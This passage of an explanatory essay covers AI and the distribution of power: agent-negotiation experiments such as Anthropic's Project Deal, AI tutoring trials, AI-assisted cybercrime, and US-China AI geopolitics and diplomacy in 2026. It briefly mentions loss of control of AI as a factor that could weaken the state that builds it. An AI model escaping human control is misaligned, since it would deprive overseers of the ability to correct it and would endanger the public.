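Norway is the usual counterexample to the oil curse. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. Pensioners also keep a great deal of political influence in democracies, although few of them work. But they live among workers whose taxes the government needs and who expect to retire themselves, so their example doesn't show what would happen if nobody's work mattered.

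Trammell and Patel are more hopeful that democracy can survive. Redistribution should become easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to make them work hard. They also suggest that power may come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being necessary for production. If many people could cause serious harm, the rich would have a reason to share. They compare this to people going to the gym when their jobs no longer keep them fit. The comparison makes the task sound easier than it is, since a society would have to give its citizens enough power to demand a share without giving them enough to cause a catastrophe.

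### When one person has a better agent

People may soon use AI agents to shop, sell and negotiate for them. Someone with a worse agent could then lose money in ordinary transactions, even if both sides had access to AI.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this on 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then negotiated without human help. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

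People with Opus as their agent completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the worse agent cost people more than a tenth of the average price. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

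Participants who got worse deals mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), participants gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results. If people had chosen at random, a split at least that uneven would have happened about a third of the time.

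However, employees exchanged goods based on only one run, in which everyone had Opus. They judged the unequal deals as lists of hypothetical purchases and sales, and people who really overpay may look more closely. The employees were also colleagues with little at stake.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in simulated sales of cars, electronics and property. Buyers with a weaker agent paid about 2% more than buyers with a strong one. Sellers with a weaker agent got 9.5% less on average and up to 14% less in some cases. For a household that spent $30,000 a year through a weaker agent, a 2% loss would come to $600.

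Weak agents also made mistakes other than bargaining badly. One small model accepted prices above its user's budget in almost 12% of cases, and several models told the seller how much they could spend. Those models are now old, but people who run a small free model on a phone may still have to negotiate with a merchant that uses a much larger one.

A more expensive model doesn't always negotiate a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports on 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Among models from the same company, the stronger one usually got more, but this didn't hold between companies. Alibaba's best model was the weakest seller and kept only 27% of the gains from a deal. Much of the split also depended on how patient users told their agents to be, which users can change for free.

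The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did. A simple check that rejects losing deals might therefore let a cheap agent protect its user from the worst outcomes.

Users' skill also affects what they gain from AI. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) describes an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The results these people got varied more than those of people who bargained for themselves, so people given the same model would still get different deals.

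*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to guarantee everyone a basic agent, or to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. It also argues that agents could reduce inequality, because online platforms already have enormous power over their users, and an agent that worked for the user could weaken that power. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) adds that consumers' agents could compare prices and flag deceptive ones. A shopper who never haggled might be better off with a mediocre agent than with none, even if the shop has a better one.

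### Who benefits from wide access

More than a billion people use AI, but most of them don't pay for it. In December 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users, according to Huxiu. That is about 8% of its weekly users. Among American employees, 53% use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026). So although many people have access to AI, they differ widely in which models they have and how much they use them.

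The benefit of AI tutors varied across three trials reported in 2026. In one, teachers in Sierra Leone led eight weeks of lessons with Google's Gemini tutor. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (June 2026) reports that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress there. A gain of that size would move an average pupil ahead of about 60% of a comparable class. The result suggests that people far from where advanced AI is developed can benefit greatly from a company's AI, although Google DeepMind was reporting on its own company's product.

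Stronger pupils gained most in that trial, so the tutor raised average results but widened the gap within the class. In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (August 2026) found only small gains from Khan Academy with an AI tutor, similar to those without the tutor, and pupils seldom used it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* by Liu and colleagues (October 2026) found that access to a tutor lowered final grades at an American university by 0.37 standard deviations. Teachers led the lessons in the one trial with a large gain, which suggests that a good teacher may matter as much as access to the model.

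Unequal access to AI does less harm in learning than in bargaining. A pupil with a decent AI tutor still learns algebra if a richer pupil has a better one, though they may later compete for the same university place. But if a seller has a better AI agent than the buyer, the buyer loses money, even if their own agent is decent. Cheap AI will therefore reduce inequality most where people want knowledge or help, and least in contests such as lawsuits, share trading and hacking.

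### Small groups with powerful tools

Individuals can now do work that once required an institution. In the autumn of 2026, an engineer named Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP's *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026). *Agentic Inequality* suggests that startups could use agents to run operations that used to need many employees. It also describes how large firms could instead gain the advantage by training better agents on their own data, attracting more users and so collecting more data.

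The small actors who gain power from advanced AI include criminals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says some of those behind the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks used illicitly resold access to models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That pace would produce about 1,600 reports in a month, about eight times the spring rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but a breach report doesn't show which tools the attacker used.

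These attacks don't necessarily take power from the strongest organizations. The British agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Large companies can afford that practice, and some had early access to Mythos Preview to find their own security flaws. A small clinic or local council often has neither the money nor the early access, so it is the more likely victim.

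Attacks by small groups also give governments a reason to restrict the best models to organisations they trust, as the American government briefly did in June. If only large companies and government agencies could use the strongest systems, fewer criminals would have them, but startups, independent researchers and political opponents would also lose access. Trammell and Patel hope that the power to do harm will keep ordinary people influential, but this could fail because governments would try to take that power away.

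## How an AI lead would change relations between states

A lead in AI gives a state power over others only if it can turn the lead into something they want or fear. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, considers a scenario in which AGI is imminent or already exists. He argues that AGI would not automatically make the United States or China dominant, because it would have to do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. He lists five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control of the AI, and political upheaval. The last two could weaken the country that built the AGI.

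Other states' responses would depend heavily on how many of them had advanced AI.

### One dominant state

If only one state had AI that gave it a large economic and military lead, it could coerce most other states by withholding its technology, disrupting their computer networks or threatening force. Nuclear powers could still refuse demands that endangered their survival, but few others could resist for long.

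Theorists of international relations disagree about what the weaker states would do. Kenneth Waltz expected states to balance against the strongest one by arming themselves and forming alliances. Stephen Walt argued that they balance against the most threatening state, which may not be the strongest. After 1945, Western Europe allied with the strongest state, the United States, because the Soviet Union was closer and seemed more dangerous. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that a large enough lead makes balancing pointless, since no realistic coalition could match the leader.

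These theories are compatible if the size of the lead changes over time. Other states would have the most reason to resist while they could still close the gap, and the most reason to give in once they could no longer catch up.

Walt's theory also suggests that a leading state can reduce resistance by seeming harmless. This is hard with AI because the same model can design medicines and find flaws in a neighbour's power grid. Treating allies badly makes seeming harmless even harder. Segal warns that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, foreign partners may stop trusting American technology and adopt it more slowly. That would be a mild form of balancing that doesn't require an alliance.

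### Two rival blocs

Segal calls today's AI world bipolar. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three.

In a world of two AI blocs, neither leader could easily coerce the other, but each could put pressure on the countries that relied on it. Those countries could bargain by threatening to change sides. When the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan Dam in 1956, Egypt turned to the Soviet Union, which financed the dam instead. A country loses some of this bargaining power once its ministries and companies have built their work around one side's AI, because switching becomes expensive.

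Waltz thought a world with two great powers was more stable than one with several. Each power has one main rival to watch and relies mostly on its own strength, so it is less likely to misjudge the situation or follow an ally into war. But this argument depends on the rivals knowing each other's strength, which is harder to judge with AI than with missiles.

Two rivals can also harm each other even when both would gain from cooperating. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who each choose a policy once. Mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but both end up choosing sabotage. As in the race model of Abraham and colleagues, repeated choices would leave more room for cooperation.

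### Many holders

If dozens of states, companies and other groups had AI nearly as good as the best, nobody could coerce a country by cutting off its access to AI, because that country could find another supplier. Coercion would instead rely on threats of harm. A small state or a criminal group could threaten cyberattacks on a much larger country, which might not be able to tell who was responsible.

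Political scientists have had a similar debate about nuclear weapons. Waltz thought their gradual spread might make states more cautious. Scott Sagan replied that military organisations make mistakes, so more nuclear powers would mean more accidents. Sagan's argument applies better to AI, because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them at almost no cost, and a group without territory is hard to deter.

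Alliances in such a world would probably be looser, because no country would need a patron to get good AI. The great powers would share an interest in keeping the most dangerous systems away from terrorists. Power would also depend more on things that spread slowly, such as factories, energy and armies, so large countries would still have a big advantage. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* explores eight scenarios, with both good and bad outcomes possible for the United States whether or not AGI is centralised.

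### Dependence without conquest

A state that leads in AI may not have to threaten other countries to make them dependent on it. In October 2026, Eric Schmidt, the historian Niall Ferguson and Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, argued in Foreign Affairs that the United States and China were building "AI empires". According to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they think that control of models, chips, infrastructure and capital makes other countries dependent on the two powers, even without conquest or alliances. A government may run public services on a model it can't inspect, and a company may build its product on a service whose owner can change its price or withdraw it overnight.

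Schmidt, Ferguson and Klaassen compare this with the British Empire, much of whose territory had little economic value. They say Britain's power came largely from controlling what world trade needed, including coaling stations, the Suez Canal, undersea telegraph cables and London's financial system. In AI, the equivalents are chips, minerals and models. Poorer countries supply some of the inputs, such as minerals from the Democratic Republic of Congo and training data labeled by workers in Kenya for a few dollars an hour.

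The British politician Tom Tugendhat also distinguishes access from independence. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, he argues that a country is sovereign in AI only if it can design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced systems itself. Very few countries meet that standard. Segal adds that companies could cut off weaker states in disputes over taxes or content moderation, so a country can depend on a foreign company as well as on that company's government.

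But the leading powers also depend on others. China responded to American tariffs in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes the United States scaling back its threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple vital parts of its economy. Cutting off supplies can also weaken a country's leverage, because it gives customers a reason to look for another supplier.

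Schmidt and his co-authors think the cost of empire is a greater danger to the leading powers than any challenger. In their trilemma, a great power can afford only two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare. Britain's government debt was about 249% of national output by 1945, and the country sold imperial assets while building a welfare state. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, slightly more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. Schmidt and his co-authors conclude that being able to pay for the AI race may matter more than reaching AGI first.

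The comparison with Britain in 1945 is not very close. Britain's debts came from two world wars, while private investors pay for most American AI. If the investment fails, shareholders and lenders will lose money before the government has to cut pensions. AI might also raise growth enough to make the debt easier to carry.

Another of their examples, HMS Dreadnought, fits better. By making Britain's own older battleships obsolete, it gave Germany a chance to catch up. Britain nearly doubled its naval spending between 1900 and 1914, just as it was introducing old-age pensions. Each breakthrough by an AI leader could likewise devalue its earlier investments and give rivals a new model to copy, so the leader would have to keep spending to stay ahead.

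### What experts expect by 2035

The Council on Foreign Relations asked more than 350 foreign policy experts how widely the ability to build frontier AI would spread by 2035. In the results, published in July 2026 as *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, 46% expected two or three actors to have it, while 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Only 10% gave an answer near the middle, between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale.

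CFR suggests that the experts may disagree about whether more computing power will keep producing better models, or may understand "diffusion" differently. If the second explanation is right, the split could exaggerate their disagreement, because two experts who both expected many countries to have models six months behind the best could have chosen opposite ends of the scale.

The experts agreed more about what would change the outcome. More than 60% thought that a government takeover of a leading AI company, or a serious AI accident, would concentrate frontier AI in fewer hands, and 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would do the same. More than 65% thought frontier AI would spread if a company released an open-source frontier model or if developing countries pooled their computing power. Just over half (54%) expected mass protests to have little effect.

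More than 70% of the experts thought a binding treaty would make the rules on AI more coherent, but 43% thought it would also concentrate capability. CFR suspects they had nuclear arms control in mind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons. An AI treaty on that model might reduce accidents while making the leaders' advantage permanent, which would give other states a good reason not to sign. Most of the experts don't expect coherent rules anyway. Their average forecast for 2035 was 32 on a scale from 0 (fragmented) to 100 (coherent).

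### Eight worlds and their policies

Governments have to choose policies before they know how far AI will spread. To compare the options, Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, describe eight possible worlds in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or stays "bounded and jagged" (impressive but uneven, and eventually limited), whether it is hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

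| World | AI progress | Catching up | Is China racing? | Main American policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a new Manhattan Project, with the strictest export controls |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Set a safe pace and share access with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Strengthen defences and stop rogue groups from getting the technology |
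| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences, or try to block others |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Yes | Invest steadily in research and spread AI through industry and the military |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | No | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Yes | Get American systems adopted abroad before China's |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | No | Make trusted systems the world's default |

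A crash programme makes the most sense in World 1, where all three assumptions hold. If each assumption has a 70% chance of holding and they are independent, the chance of World 1 is only about 34%. In World 3, a single national project would add little security because rivals would quickly copy what it built.

The value of export controls depends mainly on how hard it is for rivals to catch up, and why. Chip controls are useful if rivals need American chips, but nearly useless if China can make good ones itself. If rivals catch up through theft or distillation, the controls can still delay them for a while. Sullivan and Feldman think that in World 7, controls could even harm the United States by slowing the spread of its own products.

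The answers also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reaches superintelligence, so World 2 could quickly become World 1. An American crash programme might prompt China to race even earlier. The question about catching up may not have a single answer, since China is currently months behind in models and much further behind in chips.

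Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, then check how badly each policy would turn out in the others. This would clarify many arguments, since two officials who disagree about chip sales may actually disagree about whether China can make its own chips. But Sullivan and Feldman designed the framework for Washington and mostly assume that the United States leads, so a Chinese or Indian official would need different questions.

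### The choices as AGI approaches

Stokes divides the future into phases by how close the United States and China each are to AGI. In the first phase, both are pursuing it and must decide how much to spend on a technology that may not arrive and how much on AI that is useful now. Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but guides AI work in China much less than in Silicon Valley, and that this might never change. He wants the United States to balance short-term and long-term investments and to stop its money and technology from helping China develop AI.

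In the next phase, one country is close to developing AGI. It has to choose between finishing quickly and taking time to reassure its rival, while the rival has to decide whether to intervene. Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI. American officials could learn as much by playing the Chinese side, since China might have to decide first whether to stop the United States. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether this ambiguous period is more dangerous than the race itself.

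Once one country has AGI, it must work out how to turn the technology into wealth and influence, and whether to share it with allies. Its rival can try to catch up, copy the technology or negotiate an agreement. Stokes advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. China's leaders could easily reach the same conclusion about American AGI. If either country succeeded, the period when only one of them has AGI might be short.

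When both countries have AGI, neither can rely on it alone for an advantage, so influence over the rest of the world becomes more valuable. Stokes wants the United States to limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer alternatives compatible with democracy. He adds that these alternatives should not unnecessarily restrict other countries' choices, unlike the dependence that Schmidt and his co-authors describe.

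These phases might be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders can't observe it, so the two governments could disagree about which phase they were in. If Beijing thought American companies were about to build AGI while Washington thought it was years away, China might intervene when American officials saw no crisis. That is a good reason to follow another of Stokes's recommendations and put AGI on the agenda of talks with China.

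### US-China diplomacy in 2026

In June 2026, Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China, but Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first AI dialogue took place in September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, while Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public.

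After that visit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it wasn't clear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's state news agency, Xinhua, still called it AI in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

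According to Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries.

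Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for cooperation to guard against safety risks and keep AI "always" under human control. Xinhua's account doesn't mention military AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump also said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details.

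Bessent reported the most specific commitment, saying on television the day after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026). By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their published accounts.

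Bessent also described the agreement in two ways, first saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. If an officer launched an attack and a swarm of drones then chose its own targets, that would break the first rule but not the second. Even the first rule might not change much if people approved targets as fast as American forces struck them in Iran.

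*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect it. He also said American companies had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over chips was unresolved. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
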